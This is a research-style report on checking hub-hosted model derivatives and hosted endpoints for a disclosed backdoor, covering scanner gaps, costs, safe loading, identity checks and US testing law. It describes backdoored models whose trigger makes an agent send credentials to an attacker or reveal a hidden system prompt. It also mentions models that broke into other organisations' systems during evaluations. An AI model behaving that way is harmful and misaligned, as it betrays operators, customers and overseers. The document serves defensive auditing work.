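According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a malware scanner checks every file in a repository, the folder that holds a model, each time somebody changes the repository. The scan can take a few minutes. Another tool looks for suspicious code in pickle files. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog add their own results, and VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware, began adding its results in October 2025.

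Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025, with 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models. In January 2026, Nguyen and colleagues found only 16,977 flagged models in the company's database, perhaps because the two counts cover different kinds of finding or because uploaders had removed some of the models.

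Scanning on this scale is practical because the scanner only reads each file. It doesn't need prompts, a chat template or a GPU, the type of processor that runs large models. When someone discloses a flaw in a file format, a scanning company can write one rule and apply it to every file on the hub.

No such rule exists for the backdoor in the example. The trigger phrase isn't written out in the weights, and fine-tuning changes the weights, so there is no fixed pattern to search for.

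### How well did the scanners catch disclosed flaws?

Even for flaws in files, the scanners miss some disclosed cases. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found six vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops, two software libraries for saving and loading models. Each let a model file run an attacker's code on the computer that loaded it. Several weeks after the vulnerabilities became public, the researchers uploaded a proof of concept for each to Hugging Face, with the site's permission.

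Hugging Face labelled three of the six files unsafe and two safe. Protect AI's scanner marked the sixth suspicious, but the file never received a final label because JFrog's scanner left it in a queue, even after a second upload. The final label is the most severe one that any scanner gives, which helped because two of the three files labelled unsafe had each been caught by only one scanner.

The two files labelled safe were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. One scanner reported "No issue" and another "not a model", and the site turned these results into a "Safe" label. In a behavioural test, the equivalent verdict would be "test invalid".

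The scanners also raised false alarms. The site labelled two of four harmless Keras files unsafe because they contained a type of layer that can carry code, although the code did nothing. JFrog's scanner called both files unsafe, even though Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes it as designed to reduce such errors. Protect AI's scanner only marked them suspicious. Protect AI flags any ability to run code, whatever its purpose, because attackers can disguise harmful code as harmless.

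Ten files are too few to estimate error rates. The researchers uploaded their proofs of concept without disguising them, so a determined attacker might evade detection more often. The test also favoured the scanners because Protect AI had already added a rule for one of the six vulnerabilities after its disclosure.

A "Safe" label can also mislead people about flaws that the scanners don't look for. In a survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 people who had loaded or shared models said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a hub with security scanning. If the company's model had this label, some users might take it as evidence that the model had no backdoor. Of the five hubs in the study, only Hugging Face documented any scanning.

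### The cost of running 400 models

The computing cost of a behavioural test is roughly

$$C=P\,N\left(\frac{S}{B}+t_{\text{load}}+\frac{nk}{R}\right)$$

Here P is the price of a GPU per second and N is the number of candidate models. S is the size of each model's files and B is the download speed, so S/B is the download time. Loading takes t_load seconds. The tester runs n prompts on each model, and the GPU generates answers of k tokens at R tokens per second.

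In the example, N is 400 and S is 16 gigabytes, so the tester has to download 6.4 terabytes. With 150 prompt pairs, n is 300. By the earlier calculation, 150 prompts with the trigger give about a 95 per cent chance of finding a backdoor that works 2 per cent of the time. Suppose each answer is 512 tokens long, the limit Zhan and colleagues used, and the download speed is 1 gigabit per second.

The cloud company Nebius has charged $5.40 an hour for an Nvidia H200 GPU since 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. In the industry benchmark MLPerf v5.1, eight H200s together generated 31,383 tokens per second, or about 3,900 per GPU, according to Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown*.

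The benchmark used a 70-billion-parameter model, and an 8-billion-parameter one should run considerably faster. Newer hardware would also help. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists a record of 12,934 tokens per second per GPU for the same 70-billion-parameter model. A tester may get lower speeds, though, because companies tune their systems carefully for these benchmarks and 300 prompts may not keep a GPU as busy.

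To load a model, the software copies the weights into the GPU's memory, prepares a fast version of the model's calculations, and measures how much memory is left for the prompts. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) measured how long a popular program called vLLM takes to start. One part of the preparation took about 3 to 6 seconds even when vLLM had saved results from an earlier run. *Foundry* (2026) finds that once the weights load quickly, the main delay is recording the sequence of GPU operations so that the software can replay it. The total loading time depends on the machine, so the table assumes 60 seconds.

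| Step | Time per model | Time for 400 models | Cost for 400 models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Download 16 GB | 128 s | 14.2 h | $77 |
| Load the model | 60 s | 6.7 h | $36 |
| Generate 300 answers | 39 s | 4.4 h | $23 |
| Total | 227 s | 25.2 h | $136 |

Downloading accounts for more than half the cost, and generating the answers for about a sixth. The tester can avoid paying for an idle GPU by downloading the files to an ordinary server first. This would add the cost of the server but cut the GPU bill to about $60, and loading would then be the largest item.

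The price of renting an H200 GPU has risen 160 per cent since January 2026, according to data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even at twice the current price, the whole test would cost less than $300. Finding a GPU to rent might be harder than paying for it, since SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported earlier in the year that on-demand capacity was sold out. Long contracts are cheaper, at $2.35 an hour for an older H100 in March 2026, but hardly worth signing for a day of testing.

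The length of the answers can change which step costs the most. If the backdoor produces a fixed phrase, 32 tokens may be enough to see it, and generating all the answers for the 400 models would cost about $1.50. A reasoning model or coding agent might need 10,000 tokens per answer, which would raise the cost to about $460. Under the table's assumptions, generation becomes the largest cost once answers exceed about 1,700 tokens.

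For a jailbreak, the tester also has to pay for a judge. Scoring every answer in the example means reading about 61 million tokens. At an assumed price of $2 per million, this would cost another $123, nearly doubling the bill.

The formula leaves out labour, which could easily cost more than everything else. Suppose an engineer spends ten minutes on each derivative, finding the right template and reading a few clean answers to check that the model is working. For 400 models, that is 67 hours, which at $60 an hour would cost $4,000, about thirty times as much as the computing. Automating these checks would save far more money than finding a cheaper GPU.

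### From 400 models to nearly 3 million

The hub's staff might want to test every model on the site, because an unknown number of derivatives have no label. Hugging Face had 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, according to theCUBE Research. If each needed as much download data and GPU time as one of the 400, testing them all would take 47 petabytes of downloads and about 187,000 GPU-hours. That would cost roughly $1 million and occupy 100 GPUs for 11 weeks.

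Real models vary widely in size, so this is only a rough figure. Hugging Face (2026) gives a median of 406 million parameters for models downloaded in 2025, but a mean of 20.8 billion, because a few very large models pull up the average. Small models are quick to download and run, but each one still takes time to load. At 60 seconds per model, loading alone would cost about $270,000.

A million dollars is a lot to spend on one trigger phrase, but the tester can try several disclosed triggers on each model once it is loaded. Each additional trigger would require only another 300 answers per model, adding about $170,000 across the whole hub. If disclosures become frequent, testing for them in batches would be much cheaper than repeating the entire process for each one.

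After testing every model once, the staff could test new models as they arrive. Between January and August 2026, the number of repositories grew by 530,000, or more than 2,000 a day. About six GPUs running continuously could keep up, for around $800 a day. This estimate assumes each new model takes as long to test as one of the 400, and it doesn't count existing models whose uploaders replace the files.

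The staff can also narrow the search for undeclared derivatives without running every model. Most repositories include a small configuration file that gives the model's dimensions, such as the number of layers and their width. A fine-tuned or quantised copy of the company's model normally has the same dimensions, so the staff could test only the repositories that match. If 1 per cent matched, testing them would cost about $10,000. This filter would miss a distilled model with different dimensions, and it relies on a file that an uploader could edit.

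### Cutting the bill

Adapters are quicker to test because the tester can load the company's model once and swap in one adapter after another, instead of loading 16 gigabytes each time. If 100 of the 400 derivatives were adapters of 100 megabytes each, this would save about five GPU-hours, or $27. It works only for adapters made from the same revision of the company's model.

People also upload exact copies of models. A hub can find these without downloading anything by comparing hashes, which are short codes that depend on the entire contents of a file. If two repositories have identical weights, tokenisers, templates and settings, one test is enough for both. Matching weights alone aren't enough, because the template can also affect the result. Hashes can't identify near-copies, because changing a single byte changes the hash.

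The largest saving comes from testing the most popular models first. theCUBE Research found that 1.5 per cent of repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. Testing all of these, about 44,000 models, would cost around $15,000 by the same calculation as before. Hugging Face found that 200 models accounted for 49.6 per cent of downloads.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of how many people a flaw could affect. Hugging Face points out that automated systems can download the same small model thousands of times. A company may also download a model once and offer it to a million customers through an endpoint. The hub's staff could consider other signs of use. One flagged model in the study by Nguyen and colleagues had more than 655,000 downloads, appeared in the code of 449 software repositories, and ran in 82 public applications on Hugging Face.

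Hugging Face reports that interest in a model usually peaks soon after its release and lasts about six weeks on average. Testing models in order of recent downloads would first reach those that people are adopting now. But people who downloaded an older model may still be using it, so the staff should also consider total downloads.

Stopping early saves little money. Even if it halved the time spent generating answers for the 400 derivatives, it would save only about $12. The real saving could be smaller because a GPU processes many prompts at once. Running prompts one by one to stop after the second hit might take longer than running all 300 together. A sensible compromise is to run them in groups of perhaps 50 and check the results after each group. Stopping early is much more worthwhile when the answers are long or the judge is expensive.

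### What gets in the way of automation

Some repositories are gated, so users have to accept conditions or ask the uploader for permission before downloading the files. If the uploader approves requests by hand, the tester may wait for days or receive no reply. The licence may impose further conditions. The results should still count any models the tester couldn't test, in a separate category.

Other models download but don't run properly. An uploader may have left out the chat template, included one that doesn't match the training, or saved the tokeniser incorrectly. A program can catch some of these mistakes by asking the model a few easy questions and checking whether the answers are readable. If they aren't, it can try the base model's template. If 5 per cent of models still failed, an engineer could examine the 20 failures among the 400 derivatives, but not the 148,000 on the whole hub.

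Unusual architectures cause a similar problem. Programs such as vLLM can run only the architectures they support. A derivative of the company's model will usually have a supported architecture, but some uploaders add or remove layers, especially when merging models. Others include their own Python code and expect users to run it, so the tester has to trust that code or rewrite it.

### Loading files from strangers

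Loading a model can run untrusted code even when the uploader hasn't asked the tester to run any. A member of Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". The six vulnerabilities were all in software that its developers had promoted as a safer way to load models, so a tester can't rely on the file format or a setting called "safe mode" for protection.

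Loading only the weights is safer. PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, has an option that accepts numbers and a few simple types of data but rejects most other Python objects. Digregorio and colleagues point out that this moves the risk to the code that defines the model, which the user still has to get from somewhere. For most of the 400 derivatives, the tester can check the code for the company's model once and reuse it, without running any code the uploaders wrote.

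The tester should still isolate each model, in case the loading software has another vulnerability. One machine can download the files, and a second, temporary virtual machine can load them without access to the internet, passwords or other models' results. After the test, the tester copies only the answers out of the virtual machine, as plain text, and deletes the rest. If the model is a coding agent, the tester should score the commands it writes without running them on a real system.

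If isolating each model in a fresh virtual machine added a minute per model, testing the 400 derivatives would cost another $36. Isolation also conflicts with swapping adapters on a shared base model, because a malicious adapter file could interfere with the software and change the results for every adapter loaded after it. The tester should therefore share a loaded base model only among adapters saved as plain numbers, and run any adapter that needs its own code on a separate machine.

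File scanning can help decide which models need the most care, but a "Safe" label shouldn't exempt a model from isolation, because two of the proofs of concept had that label.

### Who could run the tests

The hub's staff are in the best position to test many models. They already have the files, so they could avoid most of the download time, and they may be able to access gated repositories without asking each uploader. They also know which models people download and can put the results on each model's page. Hugging Face already displays the findings of outside scanning companies, so it could display the results of a behavioural test the same way.

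The hub's staff lack knowledge of the flaw. They need the trigger, a scoring rule and suitable controls, and they would have to maintain tests for every disclosure. They may also worry that users will treat "not detected under these conditions" as a guarantee. A warning on a model's page may not be enough to stop people using the model. Nguyen and colleagues found references to 3,757 of the flagged models (22 per cent) in open-source projects, although some of that code may be older than the warnings.

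The company that made the base model knows its template, tokeniser and revisions. It may have saved copies from before the backdoor was introduced, which would make useful negative controls. But it can't open other people's gated repositories, and it doesn't know which unlabelled models were derived from its own. It also has a commercial reason to prefer a short list of affected models, so other people should be able to check its results.

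An outside researcher doesn't have that conflict of interest and could afford to test the 400 derivatives. Bandwidth might be a bigger problem than money, since downloading 6.4 terabytes over a 100-megabit connection takes about six days. The researcher may not have the trigger phrase, can't require uploaders to grant access, and can't put a warning on a model's page.

The three parties can mostly fill each other's gaps. The company could supply the controls and scoring rule, the hub could run the tests, and a researcher could repeat a random sample of them on separate machines. The sample should include both models that passed and models that failed.

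## What can a test of a deployed endpoint show?

The operator of an endpoint controls everything that happens between the tester's prompt and the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors usually see only a fixed interface and cannot control sampling or view the internal logs. The tester can still compare prompts with and without the phrase, but each result has more possible explanations than it would for a downloaded model.

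### What the operator controls

Most operators put a system prompt before the user's message. If the trigger is one exact input length, as in one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, the tester will miss it unless they guess how many tokens the operator adds. A system prompt can also make a sound model misbehave. In three incidents in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

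Operators may also filter the messages going into the model or the answers coming out. An operator who reads the disclosure can block the published phrase within minutes, long before replacing the model. The test then finds nothing, although the backdoor is still there and may respond to part of the phrase, as many backdoors did in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study. A filter can also be mistaken for a flaw. The trigger in Cui and colleagues' study made the model refuse to answer, and a filter that rejects messages containing the phrase would look the same from outside.

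Two simple requests help detect filters. The tester can ask the service to repeat the trigger phrase. If it does, the phrase reached the model. The tester can also ask the service, without using the trigger, to quote the attacker's output. If the quotation arrives intact, no filter is blocking that string.

Sampling settings can hide a weak backdoor. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, explains that honest providers choose their own temperatures, cut-offs and repetition penalties, usually without documenting them. Of the 36 endpoints the company could classify, 10 used roughly 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the temperature the user asked for. Suppose a derivative responds to the trigger by beginning the attacker's output with probability 0.05 and a normal answer with probability 0.95. If the service samples only from the most likely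 tokens that together make up 90 per cent of the probability, the attacker's output will never appear.

A service may also send requests to more than one model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible reasons. If a share s of requests reaches the flawed model and the trigger works on a share p of those, the tester will see a success rate of

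$$r=s\,p$$

With s at 10 per cent and p at 20 per cent, r is 2 per cent, so the tester would need 149 prompts instead of 14 to keep the chance of a miss at 5 per cent. Sending more prompts doesn't help if the service chooses the model by customer and never gives the tester's account the flawed one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of companies that resell access to models, points out that routing can depend on the account, the time, the load or the query itself. The tester should therefore spread the prompts over several days and, if possible, several accounts.

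### Reading the result

A positive result shows that the service misbehaves today. That gives customers good reason to stop using it, whether the cause is the main model, the system prompt or a second model that handles some traffic. The operator still has to find the cause, because replacing the wrong component would leave the flaw in place.

A negative result is harder to interpret. The model may not have the flaw, or a filter may be hiding it. Fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor too much for the test to detect, or the trigger phrase may not have appeared where it would activate the backdoor. Placement made a large difference in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, and it is a particular problem with coding agents, which may read the phrase in a file halfway through a long session. If an endpoint accepts only a single short message, the tester may be unable to put the phrase where an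 attacker could.

The tester also loses the positive control, because they can't run the flawed base model in the operator's service. Running it on their own server behind a similar interface would check the test software, but not the operator's filters or settings.

### How long a result lasts

Operators change their models without telling anyone, so test results go out of date. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it returned for the first token of the answer. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggested that something had changed. On average, they detected 2.2 changes a year per endpoint at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at another, Chutes. The method would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. However, only 23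 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities it needs.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token of the answer. At temperature 0, even a tiny change to the model can make the same one appear every time. The researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in 8 of them. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these changes, recording that on 29 January the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion.

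Neither method shows whether a change affected the flaw, and new hardware or software can also trigger a detection. But a detected change is a good reason to repeat the test. At the average prices in the 2026 study, hourly monitoring would cost $0.52 a year per endpoint, or about $10 for all 20 in the example. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78 per cent of the 131 endpoints they searched, so the method might work on about 16 of the 20.

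### Does the endpoint run the model it names?

If an operator says its endpoint runs one of the 400 declared derivatives, the tester can download that derivative and test it as thoroughly as they like. They then only have to check that the endpoint runs the same model, and they can do this with harmless questions, so they don't have to send the trigger to anyone.

In an early check of this kind, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 endpoints where nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. Each test compared 200 or 250 answers from the endpoint with answers from the weights Meta had published, and the most expensive test cost $0.93. Eleven of the endpoints differed from Meta's weights. Quantisation, a hidden watermark or a mistake in the sampling settings can also change the answers, so a difference doesn't prove that the company substituted another model. But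 some endpoints differed from the published weights as much as a different model would.

Later studies tested resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial services that claim to offer models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. The answers from 11 endpoints most resembled those of a model other than the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4, a 9-billion-parameter open model. On six endpoints the researchers set up themselves, the same identification method missed 5 per cent of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the genuine answers.

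The method may raise more false alarms on real services. Fang and colleagues ran it on 30 set-ups that used the advertised model with various system prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents, and it wrongly flagged 19 of them. Some of the 11 suspicious endpoints may therefore run the advertised model in an unusual configuration.

Fang and colleagues' own method uses obscure factual questions that the genuine model reliably answers the same way, right or wrong, and that other models often answer differently. It raised no false alarms on the same 30 set-ups and caught all 60 substitutions, although these figures come from its developers. On six reseller platforms, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. A test of Claude Opus 4.6 used 681 questions and cost $0.24, and one of GPT-6 Astra cost $0.67.

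The check is harder if a service sends only some requests to another model. *API-TAIL* uses the advertised model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer is. It allows for settings that shift all the answers together, then counts the answers that still stand out. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, it detected a substitute handling 10 per cent of traffic at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the test never detected it, even with 400 requests.

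That failure matters for the example because a derivative with the backdoor may also be very similar to one without it. An operator could claim to serve a clean derivative while sending a tenth of its traffic to a flawed one, and an identity check might not detect this.

Jailbreak results can also differ between a model's official endpoint and resellers' versions. Under one attack, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured a harmfulness score of 0.90 for Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoint, but only about 0.67 for the three resellers' versions. Under another attack on GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's endpoint scored 0.02 and one reseller's version scored 0.04. Results from an official endpoint therefore can't be assumed to hold for a reseller's version, or vice versa.

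### When the model has tools

Testing a backdoor trigger can cause the harm the tester is checking for. If a live service ran an agent with Zhan and colleagues' backdoor, a successful test could send real credentials to the attacker and reveal which service is vulnerable.

What a test can show depends largely on where the agent's commands run. Some endpoints return a command as text and leave the customer's software to run it, so the tester can record the command without running it. If the operator's servers run the command, the tester can't stop it.

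The tester can reduce the risk by creating a project whose credentials file contains made-up keys, with a different set for each endpoint so that a leaked key can be traced to its endpoint. They should also use a test account with no customer data, payment card or link to a real code repository.

These precautions don't protect the operator's secrets on the same machine, because the tester can't see or replace them. The operator can run a copy of the service in isolation, redirect the attacker's web address to a harmless server and record any attempt to contact it. For a backdoor like this one, the tester should get the operator's consent before sending the phrase, whatever the law says about unrequested tests.

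The copy of the phrase left in the operator's logs can also cause harm. If the operator later uses an agent built on the same model to search those logs for errors, the agent could read the phrase and carry out the attack. The tester should tell the operator when they sent the phrase and from which account, so the operator can delete it or keep agents away from it.

### Asking the operator to run the test

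The operator can avoid most of these problems by running the test itself. It knows which model and revision it uses, and it can test the model with and without the filters. If the backdoor works only without them, an outside tester would see only the negative result, while the operator would learn that the filters are protecting customers for now but that it still needs to replace the model.

The operator has a commercial reason to report that the flaw is absent. It could also make an honest mistake, such as testing the wrong copy of the model or testing it without the live system prompt.

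A test kit would make the result easier to check. It could contain the paired prompts, a scoring program and instructions for running the flawed base model as a control. The operator would return every answer, not just a verdict, along with the revision and settings. The tester could then rescore the answers and look for signs of a broken test. If the derivative is public, the tester could also run the same prompts on a downloaded copy and compare the success rates.

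None of this proves that the operator tested the model its customers use. Cryptographic methods can in principle prove that a particular model produced an answer, but Gao and colleagues point out that these methods need the operator's cooperation and were far too slow for large language models. In one system from 2022, a proof for a single prediction by a small image model took 41 minutes. An identity check with ordinary questions takes less computation, but it gives only statistical evidence. Fang and colleagues warn that an operator who spots a test can send those requests to the genuine model, so the tester should send the questions from an account the operator doesn't recognise.

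### Working through the 20 endpoints

In the example, the tester could start by asking all 20 operators which model they use, without mentioning the trigger phrase. Suppose six name one of the 400 derivatives, five agree to run the kit, three allow an outside test, and six don't reply. The results in the table are invented.

| Route | Endpoints | Flaw found | Not detected | No result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
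| Test the public file, then check the endpoint's identity | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Operator runs the kit | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Outside test with consent | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| No reply | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 4 | 9 | 7 |

The six operators in the first row never have to see the phrase. One has no result because its endpoint failed the identity check, so the test of the public file may not apply to it. For the two whose files have the flaw, the tester knows the model is affected but not whether a filter protects customers.

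The nine negatives are reassuring but don't settle the matter. Suppose that each endpoint had a 40 per cent chance of having the flaw before the test, and that the test finds 80 per cent of flaws. After a negative, the chance that an endpoint has the flaw is

$$\frac{0.4\times 0.2}{0.4\times 0.2+0.6}\approx 0.12$$

The tester would therefore still expect about one of the nine endpoints to have the flaw. If these endpoints change as often as the 53 in the 2026 study, one or two of the nine will also change within about three weeks and need retesting.

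At that study's average prices, an outside test using 300 prompts of 200 tokens each, with 512-token answers, would cost about 20 cents per endpoint. Most of the work is writing to operators, agreeing on precautions and chasing replies. For the seven endpoints without a result, customers may be more likely than the tester to get a reply, since an operator has more reason to answer someone who pays for the service.

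## What does the law allow a tester to do?

A tester needs much less permission to run a downloaded model than to send prompts to somebody else's endpoint. A tester who downloads one of the 400 derivatives runs it on their own computer, so the main limits are the model's licence and the law on harmful material. An endpoint runs on computers that belong to the operator or its hosting company, so the operator's terms of service and the law on computer misuse also apply. Courts have rarely applied these laws to tests of AI models, so lawyers mostly have to reason from cases about other systems.

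### Downloaded models

Many open models have a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which allows any use, including attempts to break the model. Other licences come with an acceptable use policy, such as Meta's for Llama 3.2, which prohibits intentionally circumventing the model's safety measures. Taken literally, this would rule out a jailbreak test even on the tester's own computer. A backdoor test is less likely to breach such a rule, unless the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests, as in De Muri and colleagues' experiments.

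The 400 derivatives may have several licences, since some developers add conditions to those of the base model. A program can read the licence from each model's label, so the tester can start with the models under permissive licences and read the other licences before running the rest. Breaking a licence would normally lead to a civil claim at most. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) notes that the law hasn't conclusively settled whether copyright covers generative models, so even the basis for a claim is uncertain. If copyright doesn't cover them, the developer would have to rely on contract.

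A developer has a stronger contract claim if the model is gated, because the user has accepted conditions to get access. These conditions may limit what the model can be used for or forbid sharing its files. If sharing is forbidden, a second tester who wanted to repeat the test would have to request access separately.

Keeping the output can also be illegal, wherever the model runs. A successful jailbreak might produce bomb-making instructions, and section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Academic research can be a reasonable excuse, but the tester would have to raise that defence. The law on sexual images of children is stricter. Creating them was illegal even in a test, so in November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection groups test whether image models can produce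 them.

For most disclosed jailbreaks, the tester can choose requests that the model is meant to refuse but whose answers are lawful to possess. They can delete each answer after scoring it, but then nobody can recheck the score. Researchers whose work the Copyright Office reviewed often published only a few examples of harmful output and shortened or redacted some of them.

### Terms of service and account bans

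A tester usually has to open an account and accept the operator's terms to use an endpoint. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. According to the brief, companies' policies at the time didn't allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security, and researchers who did so risked a ban or legal action.

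A ban is the more likely outcome. The Copyright Office describes a researcher whom the image service Midjourney banned twice after he reported that it reproduced copyrighted material. He opened two more accounts to finish the work and lost those too, along with his subscription fees. Researchers in another study left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment because repeated failed jailbreaks got their accounts suspended.

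A ban partway through a test weakens the result. If the operator suspends the tester's account after 20 of 42 planned prompts, the chance of missing a backdoor that works 7 per cent of the time rises from about 5 per cent to about 23 per cent.

Testing for a backdoor may not breach the operator's terms, because an ordinary question with an odd phrase in it isn't a request for forbidden content. But some terms prohibit any attempt to probe the service for weaknesses, which would include such a test.

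### When is access "without authorization"?

The main US law on computer misuse is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It creates criminal and civil liability for anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access they have (Gibson Dunn, 2021). For years, lawyers disagreed about whether someone with a valid login exceeded their access by breaking the rules for using the computer.

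The Supreme Court dealt with much of this question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had used his own login to look up a licence plate for money, against his department's policy. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to obtain that information, whatever his reason. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes the majority, which called the test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or can't access a system or a particular area within it.

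The majority worried that the government's reading would make millions of people criminals for breaking a computer-use policy. It also objected that guilt would depend on whether an employer worded a rule as a limit on use or on access, according to Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law*.

By this reasoning, a tester who sends the trigger phrase from their own valid account has a good argument that they haven't violated the CFAA, even if the operator's terms forbid the test. The account gives them access to the model, and the terms only restrict how they may use it. The argument wouldn't help someone who used a stolen password or read another customer's files. Wen and colleagues' backdoor is a harder case because its trigger makes the model reveal a system prompt that the operator meant to hide. A court might regard that prompt as closed to the tester.

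The Court also didn't decide whether a gate must be technical or can be set by contract, so an operator could argue that terms denying access to anyone who plans a security test are enough. Returning after a ban is even riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorization when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. The ruling predates *Van Buren*, but a tester who opened a new account after a similar letter would have to explain why the ruling no longer applied.

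### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. The department defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to improve security or safety. It will also decline most cases based only on a breach of contract terms, according to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022).

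Prosecutors have to follow the policy and consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA. If that section advises against a charge, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General before filing one, and sometimes need approval (Legal News, 2022). These checks make a federal prosecution of an honest tester less likely, but the news site Krebs on Security points out that a defendant can't use the policy as a defence in court. The department can also change the policy without asking Congress.

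The policy has no effect on civil claims under the CFAA, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. To sue, an operator normally has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The test might cost only 20 cents, but the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion can count as a loss. An operator that finds a known attack in its logs may spend a lot investigating it.

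AI research doesn't always fit the definition either. A test for a backdoor that uploads credentials should qualify, since the backdoor is clearly a security flaw, but a jailbreak that makes a model write racist jokes may not be one. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's language doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI but had not received any by January 2026.

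### When a test makes an agent act

The CFAA also covers damage to computers, which matters when the endpoint runs an agent with tools. One provision applies to people who access a computer without authorization and recklessly damage it as a result. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), of the law firm Ballard Spahr, discuss the incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during security evaluations. They argue that disabling a model's safeguards and leaving it connected to a network could amount to recklessness under this provision.

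No court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. Cohen and colleagues, three lawyers who advise companies on this kind of liability, cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), which may be the closest precedent. In that case, a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further instructions from him. The lawyers have a commercial reason to stress the risk, but the comparison seems reasonable.

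A tester who sends a published trigger to a live agent would find it harder than most people to call the outcome an accident, because the disclosure describes what the agent will do. Deleting files is damage under the CFAA, which defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems. It is less clear whether copying credentials counts. The operator's consent would remove most of the risk, but the operator can't consent for a customer whose systems the agent can also reach.

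A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritise charges against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. This makes prosecution more likely in clear cases. The order doesn't change which access is illegal, so it shouldn't affect a tester who has permission.

### Does a jailbreak circumvent an access control?

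Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) makes it illegal to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Researchers worried that a model's safeguards might be such a measure. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's recommendation. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for one that would cover tests for bias and other harmful output. The NTIA, a federal agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported enabling this research.

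The Copyright Office recommended refusing the exemption, largely because it concluded that the researchers' methods didn't violate section 1201 in the first place. It looked at three kinds of barrier:

- **Logins.** A password system does control access, and hacking one could violate section 1201. But opening a new account with valid credentials isn't circumvention, even after a ban.
- **Rate limits.** These make users wait. They don't require a user to supply information or go through a process to gain access, so they aren't access controls in the legal sense.
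- **Safeguards against harmful output.** An almost unlimited variety of prompts gets past them, and nothing suggested that the system processes a jailbreak differently from any other prompt.

The Copyright Office attributed the researchers' difficulties to the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption couldn't change. It had no evidence of similar problems with models that people run themselves. According to one study in the record, outside testers concentrate on Meta's open models because they can attack them locally without losing an account.

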